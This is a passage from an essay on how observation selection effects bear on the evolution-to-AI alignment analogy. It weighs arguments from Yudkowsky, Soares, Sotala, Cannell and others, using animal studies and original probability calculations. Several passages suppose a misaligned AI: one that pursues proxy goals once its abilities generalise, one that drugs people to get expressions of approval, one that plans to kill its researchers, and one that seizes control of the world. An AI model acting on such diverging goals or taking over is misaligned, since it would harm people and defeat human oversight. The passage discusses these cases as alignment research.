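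A species could also become cooperative by harsher means. In *Extraterrestrial Evolutionary Psychology* (Cato Unbound, 2014), Barkow imagines an ancient species in which only those who conform are allowed to breed. After a few thousand generations, this might produce superb engineers who follow every rule and have no sympathy for anyone who breaks one. Barkow also describes "obligate xenophobes", intelligent beings that are automatically hostile to other intelligent species and might search the sky for enemies. Such beings could still cooperate perfectly with members of their own species.

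### The wince

Yudkowsky and Soares think human kindness came from a series of accidents. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, they note that when you see someone drop a rock on their toe, you wince and may even feel a twinge in your own toe. They guess that our ancestors needed to predict which companions were friends and which were about to betray them. Brains are hard to predict, but an ape can use its own brain as a model because the others' brains are much like it. This modelling isn't fully separate from the ape's own feelings, so imagining another's pain hurts a little.

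They add that friendship, romantic love and family love blurred together into a general goodwill because evolution took shortcuts before our ancestors were smart enough to work out whom it benefited them to help. Aliens who were better at mathematics before they began living in large groups might instead have evolved exact instincts about kinship, feeling one way about someone who shared 50% of their genes and another about someone who shared 12.5%. They would form alliances based on shared genes or an explicit understanding, and might never develop a feeling of fellowship that could extend to anybody. Aliens with family structures like those of ants, whose workers are closely related to their queen, might not need such a feeling either.

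Accidents of culture also shaped how much humans care about outsiders. Yudkowsky and Soares point to the role of Christian universalism in ending slavery, and note that hardly anyone has tested whether a society can stay universalist for a century or two without such a religion. They would be "only saddened, not shocked" to find that just 1% of alien species cared about outsiders like us, though they don't offer 1% as an estimate. They still think an alien society is much more likely to care than an AI trained on synthetic problems and human text.

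I think the history of slavery is better evidence about the filter than the thought experiments are. Seventeenth-century England produced Newton and the Royal Society while its merchants were shipping enslaved people across the Atlantic. Humans later built computers while keeping billions of animals in factory farms. It seems a species can do science without much concern for outsiders. The English may have had a capacity for wider concern that science needed, but anyone who argues this would have to explain what the capacity contributed when people were barely using it.

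The story about the wince supports Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion less than they suggest. Members of any evolved species will have similar brains, so any such species could use the shortcut of modelling others on oneself. That would make some empathy within a species fairly common among evolved minds. The shortcut would do much less to produce concern for other species, because the more an alien's mind differs from yours, the worse your own brain is as a model of it.

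### Contingent or unnatural?

Soares's *Niceness is unnatural* (2022) replies to people who hope that an AI would become kind if it were trained among other agents and rewarded for treating them well. It first gives their best evidence, which is that sociopaths haven't taken over the human population. On this view, people are good at spotting those who want a deal but don't care about them, so those who don't care do worse. Perhaps actually caring is the most reliable way to be trusted.

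Soares answers that kindness ultimately helped our ancestors have more children, but that there are other ways to get the same benefits. A creature could build a record of honesty, have a mind that others can inspect, or merge completely with a potential ally. Even creatures that adopt some of each other's aims could differ in how much weight they give those aims, how long they stay patient, and which kinds of cheating they notice. Power corrupts humans, and a slightly different kind of power might corrupt an alien in a way nobody thought to guard against. Finally, a mind that reflects on itself might discard its kindness. If it noticed that it was kind only to people it could see, it might extend the kindness to everyone else or decide that being kind was a mistake.

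In the discussion under Soares's *Niceness is unnatural*, one commenter, who had reviewed the theory of human values that Pope and TurnTrout worked on, agreed that recreating the selection pressures on our ancestors would be a hopeless way to get a kind AI. The reviewer also thought it unnecessary, because the effects of whatever accidents led to human kindness are now present in the design of human minds, which researchers could study directly. The reviewer expected a mind that already valued altruism, and approved of valuing it, to avoid any change that would foreseeably remove it. Another commenter objected to the title, arguing that kind behaviour is common in nature and that Soares should have called niceness contingent.

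A long list of accidents that made humans kinder could mean that kindness is rare or that it is common. Suppose there were five such accidents, each with an independent 20% chance of happening to a given species. If kindness needs all five, only about 0.03% of species will have it. If any one is enough, about 67% will. Soares and Yudkowsky describe several things that made humans kinder, but they don't show that each was necessary for kindness. If the effects mostly added up, other species should have had helpful accidents of their own, and we have no particular reason to think we had more than average.

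One commenter asked what reason, apart from anthropics, there was to think the result is so sensitive to details. Another wanted experiments. Nobody can experiment on intelligent aliens, but researchers could study animals that help each other and never developed science, because the observation selection effect doesn't apply to them.

### Rats, elephants and parrots

If rats were indifferent to each other, we would still be here to notice it. In *Empathy and Pro-Social Behavior in Rats* (2011), Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason shut a rat in a small plastic tube inside an arena, with a door that only its free cagemate could open. Over repeated daily sessions, 23 of 30 free rats learned to open the door. When the tube was empty or held a toy, only 5 of 40 did. When there was also a second tube full of chocolate, the free rats usually opened both and left some for the trapped rat.

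Silberberg and colleagues (2014) argued from their own version of the experiment that the rats may open the door simply because they want company. Ben-Ami Bartal's group had found that rats kept opening the door even when the trapped rat came out into a separate space, but the two groups disagree about what that shows. A rat might also open the door to stop distress calls it finds unpleasant. These motives are hard to tell apart because rats can't report them.

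A follow-up by Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues (2014) is more relevant to outsiders. Rats freed strangers of their own strain but not of an unfamiliar one. After living with one rat of the other strain, they also freed strangers of that strain. Rats raised from birth with a different strain helped strangers of that strain but not of their own. So the rats weren't choosing whom to help by genetic kinship, as Yudkowsky and Soares's mathematical aliens might. They helped rats of strains they had lived with, including strangers, but not rats of unfamiliar strains.

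Plotnik and de Waal (2014) watched 26 captive Asian elephants in Thailand and recorded how the others responded when one became distressed. Bystanders touched the distressed elephant with their trunks and called to it more than they did in comparable calm periods. This looks like consolation, but the study was observational, so the bystanders may have been alarmed themselves and seeking reassurance.

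Parrots are more distant relatives. Brucks and von Bayern (2020) taught eight African grey parrots and six blue-headed macaws to trade metal tokens for nuts, then gave one bird all the tokens and its neighbour access to the trading window. Seven of the eight greys passed tokens across the first time they had the chance, though they got nothing for it. The macaws mostly kept theirs. The samples were small and the birds were hand-raised, but because both species are clever and social, the difference is some evidence against the idea that intelligence and social life reliably produce generosity.

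### What mammals have in common

Shared ancestry weakens this evidence, as it did for intelligence. Suppose social feelings grew out of the bond between mothers and young in some early mammal, and no lineage could have produced scientists without this bond. Rats and elephants would then have inherited it from the same ancestors as we did. Their helpfulness would show how readily mammals extend an existing bond to companions, but not how often evolution produces the bond. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that the roots of empathy may go back long before primates.

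The greys are harder to explain this way, since our last common ancestor with birds was not a mammal and probably had a much simpler social life. But hormones closely related to oxytocin, which plays a part in bonding, occur throughout the vertebrates, so birds and mammals may have evolved helpfulness separately from the same chemistry. Helpfulness in an animal without that shared chemistry would be better evidence, but the social insects, the obvious candidates, mostly help their relatives.

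All of these animals were helping members of their own species, and the rats helped only some members of theirs. So the animal evidence makes it less likely that helping companions is an accident of human history, but it gives little support to the idea that evolution usually produces concern for other species.

A species probably can't discuss alignment unless it can coordinate in large numbers, pass on what it learns and get most of its members to follow shared rules. Under SSA, finding these traits in ourselves is therefore almost no evidence about how often evolution produces them. Some fellow feeling may also be required, if it is the easiest way for evolved brains to keep large groups together, though conformists and ant-like colonies might manage without it. Concern for outsiders is the least likely of these traits to be required, so the fact that humans have some of it is still evidence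 about how often it evolves. But that evidence comes from a single species, which showed very little such concern for most of its history.

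## Does selection weaken the claim that evolution failed to align humans?

People who think evolution turned out well cite human kindness, while those who think it failed point out that humans don't pursue reproductive fitness, even now that we know what it is. We need to test the second observation for selection effects too, by asking whether anyone in a position to notice such a mismatch could have failed to find one.

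### From bottle caps to condoms

Hubinger and colleagues gave an early technical version of the argument from failure. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because its designers searched for a shape that would, but the cap doesn't search. Human brains do search, by comparing possible plans, so they can produce behaviour that natural selection never tested, such as building computers. A mind of this kind could keep all its abilities in a new situation but use them for the wrong goal, like the maze agent that learned to seek red things instead of doors.

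Yudkowsky used the analogy as a warning in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky argues that natural selection optimised our ancestors very strictly for one simple measure, yet they did not come to pursue it. Training an AI hard on an exact loss function therefore doesn't by itself produce a mind that keeps pursuing that loss in new conditions. Yudkowsky also stresses that human drives separated from reproduction long after farming began, when a great deal of new technology, including contraception, arrived in a very short time by evolution's standards and many of the assumptions that had kept the two together failed at once.

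In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares uses "sharp left turn" for the point at which an AI's abilities start to work far outside the conditions of its training, and expects its alignment to fail at the same point. Our ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and they could not have reasoned about genes. When their descendants became able to reason about genes, they didn't start eating for the sake of their genes, and they invented condoms.

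Soares supports this with a thought experiment in which you could rewire your brain to stop enjoying good meals and eat only when you calculated that eating would help spread your genes. The rest of your mind would be upgraded to make the calculation easy. He observes that people aren't tempted, although clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate. In an earlier essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky describes beings who already live this way. They would give up sweets as soon as eating them hurt their chances of reproducing. Grandmothers would kill themselves once they became a net drain on resources, and would look after their grandchildren until then.

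Both writers argue that a mind can correct a false belief when its predictions fail, but that nothing similar corrects a goal that merely happened to coincide with the outer objective during training and later diverges from it. Many kinds of training therefore push a mind towards the same accurate ways of thinking, but not towards any particular goal. As Yudkowsky puts it, "Capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far."

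Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book illustrates the argument with sugar. Prehistoric people who sought out energy-rich food survived more often, but selection gave them a liking for sweetness rather than for energy itself. Their descendants made sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides no energy. In AI Frontiers' summary, an AI trained to win human approval might likewise find, once it had more power, that it could get expressions of happiness by drugging people. Robin Hanson's review, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), paraphrases the argument as a claim that knowing how a mind was shaped does little to help predict what it will want in other conditions.

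### Could fitness-seekers have built telescopes?

This analysis is original, and its figures are arbitrary. Suppose learned goals match the outer objective in either 90% or 10% of intelligent species, and you initially think these two hypotheses are equally likely. You then find that your own species has a mismatch. The chance of this was 10% under the first hypothesis and 90% under the second, so your credence that matches are rare rises from 50% to 90%.

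If only mismatched species ever develop science, every species that discusses the question will find a mismatch in itself. Under SSA, with scientific observers as the reference class, the ratio then falls to 1, and you learn nothing from the mismatch. Under SIA, it stays at 9 as long as both hypotheses imply equally many intelligent species.

Science does not seem to require a mismatch between goals and fitness, since beings who deliberately pursued fitness would have many uses for science. Medicine would keep their children alive, and better crops would feed more of them. They could even study the stars for a salary and spend the money on their offspring. The main obstacle is that a published discovery also helps the discoverer's genetic rivals, so fitness-seekers would be tempted to keep their results secret. This could slow their science but probably would not prevent it.

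A mismatch might still help a species develop science, and even a moderate advantage matters under SSA. If mismatched species were twice as likely as matched ones to develop science, the ratio would fall from nine to about five, and if they were ten times as likely, it would fall to about two. However, population size could have the opposite effect, because fitness-seekers would presumably have a lot of children. If a matched species had ten times as many members as a mismatched one, the probability that a random observer belonged to a mismatched species would be only 1% on the first hypothesis and 47% on the second, so the ratio would rise to about 43. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so there is no good reason to move far from nine in either direction.

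A stricter definition of a match would require a species to aim at genetic fitness as an explicit concept. Our ancestors could not have met this definition, because Darwin and Wallace published the theory of natural selection only in 1858, and neither could any other species whose motives evolved before its first biologists. On this definition, hardly anyone should have found the 90% hypothesis plausible, and a mismatch is no surprise. The nine-to-one figure is informative only if a match has the looser meaning of wanting as many surviving descendants as possible, which a species could do without knowing any biology.

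### The moon landing was guaranteed

The claim that capabilities generalise further than alignment compares how far each generalised in humans, but observation selection guaranteed that we would find our capabilities had generalised. A species whose abilities had stopped working outside its ancestral environment would never have built rockets or computers, and would not be discussing AI.

Suppose, in another original calculation, that a species has a 10% chance of having abilities that carry over to radically new conditions and, independently, a 10% chance of having goals that do. Abilities and goals are then equally robust, but only species whose abilities carried over discuss AI, and 90% of those will find that their goals did not. If goals carried over only 1% of the time, 99% would find this. The likelihood ratio between the two cases is 1.1, so our history is almost no evidence that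 goals are *more* fragile than abilities. Similarly, a university that admits students only on their maths results will find that most of them are better at maths than at history, even if neither subject is harder.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because AI developers also keep the systems whose abilities generalise, and the others aren't very dangerous. Developers need to know how often goals carry over *in capable minds*. Humans are one example, and the nine-to-one calculation still applies to them. Yudkowsky and Soares's explanation, that the world corrects false beliefs but not unintended goals, also doesn't depend on how we came to observe our own case. If that explanation is right, goals carry over less reliably than abilities, but human history does little to confirm it.

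### Three generations after the pill

Another selection effect concerns when observers look. Culture changes much faster than genes, so a species that can build computers has probably transformed its surroundings within a few generations, too quickly for its drives to adapt.

To illustrate the delay, suppose that 1% of people start out with an inherited desire for a large family and that, now that people have contraception, this desire gives them the same four-to-three fitness advantage that Sotala's dark moths had. After three generations, only about 2.3% of people would have the desire. It would take 16 generations, or roughly 400 years, to reach half the population. The contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960, less than three generations ago.

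This estimate is also original and ignores most of genetics and all of culture, but it shows why we can't tell from the present mismatch whether evolution has failed permanently or is only lagging for now. Either way, people who are just learning to build AI should expect to find that their drives no longer suit their circumstances. A generation picked at random from the past 200,000 years would almost certainly have consisted of foragers whose desires served reproduction fairly well.

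Looking at humans today can mislead us about how well selected drives serve the outer objective under the conditions that shaped them. But Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about what happens just after a mind's abilities have leapt ahead, and for that question the present is the right time to look. Selection might eventually produce people who use contraception only when it helps their genes, but a similar correction in AI would be little comfort if it came after the damage.

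### One case, two uses

The human case can be used to show that misalignment is possible or to estimate how often it occurs. One example is enough to show that it's possible. If selection for fitness produced reasoning minds that don't pursue fitness, then optimising hard for a simple measure doesn't always produce a mind that pursues it, and no selection effect can change that. Selection effects matter when we estimate how often misalignment occurs, because we then have to draw conclusions about cases we can't see.

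Estimating how often this happens is much harder with a single species. Suppose you start by treating every frequency of mismatch between 0% and 100% as equally likely. Finding one mismatch raises your average estimate from 1/2 to 2/3, but still leaves a one-in-four chance that most species have no mismatch. If science were impossible without a mismatch, then under SSA the finding wouldn't even raise the average above 1/2.

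Yudkowsky uses the case in both ways. In the list, he calls it the one data point that features the phenomenon in question, and advises suspicion of people who ignore it in favour of other evidence. The only known example deserves attention, but it can't justify near-certainty about the next one, so most of his confidence has to come from the theory about beliefs and goals.

The eight billion humans also aren't separate examples, since they share nearly all their genes and a single evolutionary history. But the differences among them are some evidence. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that engineers want repeatable results, but natural selection produced people with widely differing values. They grant that some of these differences come from disagreements about facts and would disappear with more knowledge. A species with more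 uniform values could presumably do science too, so we weren't bound to find this much variety.

### Was fitness ever the target?

All of this assumes a mismatch between evolution's target and human goals. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Sotala argues that evolution had no single fixed target. If you breed moths for pale wings, the genes for pale wings will have the highest fitness, but it would be odd to say that you were optimising for fitness. The fitness calculation is the same when birds do the selecting. Selection can even lower a population's average fitness. When a few bushes evolve trunks, they shade their neighbours and take over. Once every plant is a tree, they all grow wood with energy that could have gone into fruit.

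A commenter on the essay accepted most of the biology but not the conclusion. Dark wings spread in sooty cities because they helped moths survive and reproduce, so survival and reproduction describe the target better than any colour does. With a breeder, the causes run the other way, and the preferred colour determines which animals are fit. AI training can have shifting targets too. The Go-playing program AlphaGo might learn a tactic that beats weak opponents early in training but stops working once its opponents find a defence. In the commenter's version of the argument, selection favoured certain drives because of what they led to in the ancestral environment, and people still have those drives, but they lead to something else in the modern world.

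Sotala replied by separating two claims. Sotala agrees with the weaker one, that if we train an AI to pursue a goal in one context, we have no particular reason to expect it to keep doing so when the context changes enough. The stronger claim is that we have good reason to expect the AI's behaviour to become almost unrecognisable, and Sotala thinks human history counts against this. People play computer games to pass the time, enjoy a story or feel competent, and the first hunter-gatherers did other things for much the same reasons.

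The commenter thought the weaker claim was enough for the argument, because an old drive can suddenly produce very new behaviour. People had always been curious, cared about others and feared death, but for most of history they could do nothing about smallpox, and then they eradicated it. A drive we like much less could produce new behaviour just as suddenly.

One example is enough to support the weaker claim, that optimization can produce goals that diverge from its target. The stronger claim is about how far goals usually diverge, and a single species is weak evidence for that, regardless of any selection effect.

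### Fewer children

Sotala also disputes the contraception example, arguing that people limited their families long before modern contraceptives. The Ache, foragers in Paraguay, disposed of about a fifth of their children. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, researchers recorded 54 infanticides in 141 births. Foragers have to carry and feed their children for years, while farmers can soon put theirs to work, and farmers have larger families. Sotala concludes that evolution gave people a mechanism for weighing children against other things, and that this mechanism still works as it always has. Modern life may be more like foraging than farming, as Hanson has suggested.

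This may be true, but it wouldn't remove the mismatch. A forager who couldn't carry two infants might have raised more surviving children by keeping only one. A wealthy couple who stop at one child have fewer descendants than they could. The couple may be weighing children in the same way the forager did, but they pass on fewer copies of their genes as a result instead of more, as the commenter's version of the argument predicts.

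In its 2024 population estimates, the United Nations put the world average at about 2.25 births per woman, down from around five in the 1960s. More than half of all countries were below 2.1, roughly the rate a population needs to replace itself. South Korea recorded 0.75 in 2024. At that rate, each generation is little more than a third the size of the one before.

These figures don't show that people have stopped wanting children. Sotala cites a 2022 study in which 78% of respondents had children or wanted them. The human population also grew very slowly for most of prehistory, so the average woman can't have had many more than two children who lived to have their own. The present world average is close to that. The clearer sign of a mismatch is that many people could now raise six or seven children safely but don't want to.

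Observers may also have been likely to find low birth rates. Science depends on people who spend decades in education, and parents who pay for long educations tend to have fewer children. If this holds for other species, small families will be common among those that study their own birth rates. Such a species could still be choosing small families for the sake of its genes, so birth rates are weaker evidence than our reaction to Soares's offer to rewire our brains.

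### Eight out of ten

In *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight suggests splitting the question in two. Evolution could have failed to break reproductive fitness down into the right simpler goals, or it could have failed to make us pursue those goals. Dynomight took seven goals from a psychological model of human motives and scored, out of ten, how strongly modern people still pursue each one. Status got 10, physical needs 9.5, self-protection 9, finding a mate 8, keeping a mate 8, parenting 7, and friends and family 6. The average is 8.2, though Dynomight says the numbers are made up.

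Dynomight draws two opposite conclusions. The first is that we pursue the simpler goals well, but they were the wrong goals. The best way to spread your genes today would be to forget about friends, sex and money and devote your life to donating sperm or eggs. One Dutch donor may have a thousand children, but most people don't want to copy him. The second conclusion is that evolution did remarkably well. With birth control, people could have stopped having babies, but they freeze their eggs and go through difficult fertility treatments to have them.

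Dynomight is aware that it is easy to choose goals that suit the answer. For example, modern people are very good at watching short videos on their phones, but nobody would count that as a success for evolution. The seven goals are better because they plausibly helped our ancestors reproduce. But a list of motives based on studies of living people will tend to leave out drives that mattered to our ancestors but have since faded. That would make the average score too high even if every score were accurate.

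The choice of description matters more here than the selection effect. The earlier calculation favours the pessimistic hypothesis by nine to one if we count humans as a mismatch because they don't pursue fitness, but it favours the optimistic one by nine to one if we count them as a match because they score 8.2. A tenfold filter on which species develop science would only have reduced the first ratio to two to one.

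### A taste for prestige

Eli Tyre's *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* (2024) had already cited social status, the goal with the top score, as a reason to doubt that evolution had failed so badly. What counts as high status varies widely between cultures, but people reliably learn what it is where they live. Some then spend decades pursuing it through careers that did not exist when humans evolved.

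Tyre later called the post badly written and narrowed its claim. According to one explanation of the mismatch, evolution could not have made us want fitness itself, because it could only make us want things we perceive almost directly, such as sweetness or a pretty face. Tyre thinks this fits male sexual preferences, since men don't find a woman less attractive on learning that she is infertile. But it doesn't explain the desire for status, since people want a good reputation even on internet forums where they never see anyone's face. So evolution can sometimes give a mind an abstract, long-term goal. Tyre adds that this does not mean evolution succeeded in aligning humans, or that alignment is easy.

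Even the narrower claim may be partly an illusion. Tyre wondered whether "status" is only a name for whichever parts of an ancestral drive survived into modern life. One commenter argued that if different genes had made us seek slightly different things, we would have called those things status. Learning that grooming is a mark of status in some primates had not made this commenter want to be groomed more often. Another commenter suggested that the drive begins with noticing that other people feel good about us, a mechanism evolution could use for some social goals but not for an arbitrary concept such as genetic fitness.

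Observers may also have been bound to find something like a status drive in themselves. Scientists share their discoveries with strangers partly for the credit, and Newton and Leibniz fought over who had invented calculus. If science depends on a desire for recognition that can extend to new pursuits, few species without that desire will ever discuss AI. Under SSA, finding it in ourselves would then be weak evidence of how often evolution produces abstract goals, although it would still prove that evolution can produce them.

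## Does selection weaken the claim that evolution succeeded?

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Cannell argues that evolution should be judged by how well the species did by evolution's own measure, not by what individual people want. Humans did far better by that measure than any other great ape. This argument from success also relies on a fact that observers may have been bound to find.

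### Judging by the score

Cannell begins with the disaster that people fear from AI, in which developers build a system to serve human goals, it turns out to have other goals, and humanity goes extinct. This outcome scores zero by the developers' measure. The equivalent in evolution would be a species that became so clever it lost interest in reproducing and died out. Our ancestors' brains did become vastly more powerful, but their population grew enormously.

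This argument doesn't require anyone to want fitness. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, Cannell points out that human brains have spent roughly the last ten thousand years reshaping the world to suit their own goals, which only roughly track fitness. If the difference between those goals and fitness mattered much, the resulting world should score badly for fitness. It scores extremely well, so Cannell concludes that the difference had little effect. On this view, when Soares brings up condoms, he is criticizing one detail of a design that works.

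Cannell also thinks evolution had safeguards. A few people do try to have as many children as possible, and some men have risked long prison sentences to father more. If everyone else stopped having children, the genes that encourage such behaviour would become more common. People's goals also stray from reproduction in different directions, so a large population can do well by evolution's measure even if almost everyone in it has other goals.

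The protection that large numbers provide would disappear if a single AI suddenly took over the world. Cannell compares this to one medieval person gaining control of everything by magic, and estimates a 50% to 90% chance that the resulting world would still do reasonably well in terms of fitness. The remaining 10% to 50% is a very high risk of disaster.

Cannell's bar for success is low. One commenter guessed that the future would achieve about 1% of what evolution could have got out of humanity, and called that a failure. Cannell answered that the world's richest people own only a tiny fraction of the wealth anyone could own, yet nobody calls them failures at being wealthy. A low bar is reasonable for someone whose main worry is extinction. But it means the arguments from failure and from success can both be right, since people could ignore fitness almost completely and still leave plenty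 of descendants.

### Two genes

TekhneMakre mainly objects that natural selection doesn't favour large populations. Suppose a species has two genes. Gene A makes its carriers reproduce slightly more than their neighbours, but each copy makes every member of the species reproduce slightly less. Gene B has the opposite effects. Gene A will spread until every animal has it, even if the species then dies out, and gene B will disappear.

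This happens because the harm from gene A falls equally on carriers and non-carriers, so it doesn't change which of them have more offspring on average. If carriers always have 5% more offspring than non-carriers, the gene's share will keep growing even while the population halves.

Selection favours genes that increase their *relative* frequency in the gene pool. A population of eight billion doesn't count as success by this measure, because the shares of a gene's variants add up to 100% in a population of any size. Success depends on whether people increase the share of their own genes when they have the chance, and TekhneMakre thinks they very obviously don't. TekhneMakre grants that selection comes closer to favouring total numbers while a species has room to grow, but a growing species soon fills the available space.

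One commenter objects that relative frequency gives absurd results. A gene that cut a species from a million animals to ten would get a perfect score if all ten carried it, and it is unclear what the score would be if the species went extinct. Cannell replies to the two-gene example that selection acts on groups and species as well as on individuals. If gene A does too much damage, populations with some defence against it will replace those without one, and organisms have many defences against genes that copy themselves at the expense of the rest. TekhneMakre answers that nearly all the selection in human evolution took place within the gene pool rather than between species.

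TekhneMakre seems to be right about how selection works. The example shows that a gene can succeed while its species fails, so selection within a gene pool doesn't optimize for a thriving species. TekhneMakre also complains that you will never find misalignment if you take the most extreme result of any search and say it was the goal all along. This is a little unfair to Cannell, because a species can fail Cannell's test by dying out.

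The two also disagree about whether the success will last. TekhneMakre argues that technology is useful for almost any goal, so the human population would have grown as people became more powerful, whatever they wanted. To find out what they want, you have to look at what they do when they no longer need power for something else. TekhneMakre, like some others in the debate, hopes that humanity will eventually stop depending on DNA. Cannell calls it circular to count this as a failure of evolution, because it hasn't happened. A commenter objected that if researchers could read an AI's thoughts and found it planning to kill them, they would have strong evidence before it acted. Cannell agreed that observed thoughts are evidence, but said that predictions about what will follow from them are not. By that standard, what people say they want for the future is also evidence, though people who discuss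 leaving their bodies behind on internet forums are not typical.

### Who counts eight billion?

Any species able to build AI is probably very numerous. Making computers takes miners, machinists, universities, and farmers to feed everyone involved. A species with a few hundred thousand members, like chimpanzees, could hardly manage it. A species that became intelligent and then dwindled would never come to debate AI alignment.

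Another original calculation uses arbitrary figures. Suppose that greater intelligence makes a species flourish in 90% of cases on an optimistic hypothesis and in 10% on a pessimistic one, and that the other species dwindle before they can build computers. Under SSA, with technological observers as the reference class, every observer in that class belongs to a flourishing species on both hypotheses. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so the existence of eight billion humans is not evidence for either hypothesis. Under SIA, the ratio is nine to one in favor of the optimistic hypothesis, provided that both hypotheses imply the same number of species that become intelligent.

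There may be more humans than AI development requires, and that excess could be evidence that evolution succeeded. But flourishing species also contain most of the observers, so under the self-sampling assumption (SSA) an observer should expect to belong to an especially populous species.

### The cities of the elephants

Cannell acknowledges the selection effect, accepting that we wouldn't be here if intelligence had too often destroyed the species that evolved it. But we could still have found signs of earlier failures. Cannell imagines intelligent dinosaurs that suddenly died out, the ruined cities of early relatives of elephants, and a lost civilisation of whales. If intelligence often made species stop reproducing, we should expect to find signs like these, but we haven't found any.

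A commenter gave three possible explanations for the missing ruins. The first is that intelligent species rarely become misaligned with evolution. The second is that they often do, but intelligence itself is rare. The third is that the first intelligent species usually moves beyond biology and leaves no room for a second. The commenter favoured some combination of the last two.

A simple model, original to this report, shows how much we can learn from the absence of ruins. Let m be the average number of earlier technological species that would have arisen on a planet like Earth by now, if they arose at random and independently. Let q be the share of them that die out. Suppose that any species that survives prevents a later species like ours from evolving, and that ruins always last.

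The chance that no earlier species survived is e^(−m(1−q)), where e is about 2.718. The chance that no earlier species arose at all is e^(−m). Dividing the second by the first gives e^(−mq), the chance that a later species will find no ruins, given that it exists. The table applies these formulas to a million planets, assuming that every planet without a survivor produces a later species.

| Earlier species expected (m) | Share that die out (q) | Planets with a later species | Later species that find no ruins | Chance that a later species finds none |
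|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | 741,000 | 50,000 | 7% |
| 3 | 10% | 67,000 | 50,000 | 74% |
| 0.01 | 90% | 999,000 | 990,000 | 99.1% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 991,000 | 990,000 | 99.9% |

The missing ruins can be good evidence for Cannell's view if you treat yourself as a random member of a later species, as SSA does with that reference class. If the expected number of earlier species, m, is three, the missing ruins favour, by 11 to one, the hypothesis that few die out. But if m is 0.01, the ratio is almost exactly one, because there would probably be no ruins under either hypothesis. The hard-steps model implies that m is well below one if the last step to a technological species was hard, so Cannell's inference works best if technological species evolve easily.

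SIA gives a different answer because it depends on the number of later species that find no ruins, rather than the share. With m at 3, that number is 50,000 whether 10% or 90% of technological species die out. If most survive, a later species is much more likely to find no ruins, but there are far fewer later species because survivors already occupy most of the planets, and the two effects cancel exactly. They cancel because a planet has neither ruins nor survivors only if no earlier technological species arose there, and how such species usually end doesn't affect whether one arises.

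SSA gives the same answer as SIA if the reference class also includes the survivors and every planet has about the same number of observers. Under both hypotheses, a million planets are then inhabited and 5% of observers belong to a later species that finds no ruins. If survivors have larger populations than later species, the evidence even favours the hypothesis that most technological species die out. Cannell's inference therefore needs a reference class that excludes the species that succeeded.

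### Would the ruins still be there?

The model assumed that ruins last forever. In *The Silurian Hypothesis*, Schmidt and Frank (2018) asked what would remain of an industrial civilisation that existed many millions of years ago.

Very little would remain of the buildings of a civilisation that existed millions of years ago. Our own cities cover less than 1% of Earth's surface, and the oldest large area of exposed land, in the Negev Desert, is only about 1.8 million years old. The ocean floor is continually recycled, so its oldest sediment is about 170 million years old. Fossils are also rare: palaeontologists have only a few thousand nearly complete skeletons from all the dinosaurs that ever lived, and a species that had existed for as short a time as ours might not appear in the fossil record. Schmidt and Frank conclude that we would be unlikely to find objects or fossils from any civilisation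 more than about four million years old.

A civilisation might leave clearer traces in the chemistry of rocks. Ours will probably appear in ocean sediment as a layer a few centimetres thick, with unusual carbon isotopes from fossil fuels, signs of sudden warming and higher concentrations of some metals. But natural events have left similar layers. About 56 million years ago, a rapid release of carbon warmed the planet by 5 to 7°C, and almost all the known chemical changes were similar in direction and size to those humans are causing. Plastics or plutonium from a nuclear war would be more distinctive, but nobody knows how long plastics remain detectable in sediment, and another species might never have made them. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) suggests also looking for strange geological structures left by large mines.

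A long-lived civilisation may not be easier to find, since it would probably have had to learn to live sustainably and so would leave fewer traces. Schmidt and Frank also consider only industrial societies. A species could have had language, farms and mud-brick towns, then lost interest in having children, without leaving even a chemical layer in the sediment.

Catastrophes make it less likely that a later species will find the ruins of an earlier one. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) consider the half-joking suggestion that some dinosaurs became intelligent before an asteroid killed them. The impact would probably have made Earth unsuitable for new observers too, because recovery from a mass extinction seems to take tens of millions of years. By then, most of the ruins would have disappeared. Any that remained might not show whether their builders had died because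 of their goals or because of an asteroid.

Suppose we would detect only one in ten of the model's extinct technological species. With m at 3, the chance that a later species finds no trace of them is 76% if most die out and 97% if few do, so the ratio in favour of "few" falls from 11 to about 1.3. SIA now favours "most" by nearly nine to one. If ruins rarely last, almost all we know is that no earlier species still holds the planet, which is what we would expect if such species usually die out. With m at 0.01, the evidence is again very weak under either rule.

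None of this makes an earlier civilisation likely. Schmidt and Frank strongly doubt there was one, and Frank told the University of Rochester that they had seen no evidence of one. But if intelligent dinosaurs had existed, we probably wouldn't know.

### One eruption in eleven million years

Humans are also a test of Cannell's claim. Our ancestors developed language and built cities without dying out, but this may not show that intelligent species usually survive these changes. Ćirković and colleagues argue that survival of this kind can make a danger look smaller than it was. They discuss natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcano eruptions. No observer can find a disaster in their planet's past that made observers impossible, so the record will make the deadliest events look rarer than they are. Ćirković and colleagues call the missing histories the anthropic shadow.

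Ćirković and colleagues give the example of an eruption that has probability P of happening in a million years, and that our ancestors would survive with probability Q. If P is 1/2 and Q is 1/10, there is a 50% chance of no eruption and a 5% chance of an eruption that they survive. Among the histories that still contain humans, the share with an eruption is 5/55, or 1/11. The true probability is therefore 5.5 times what survivors would estimate from their own history. This factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero, so Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in estimates from our own history for events that would certainly have killed us. Evidence from elsewhere is safer. For example, astronomers can estimate how often stars explode by observing other galaxies.

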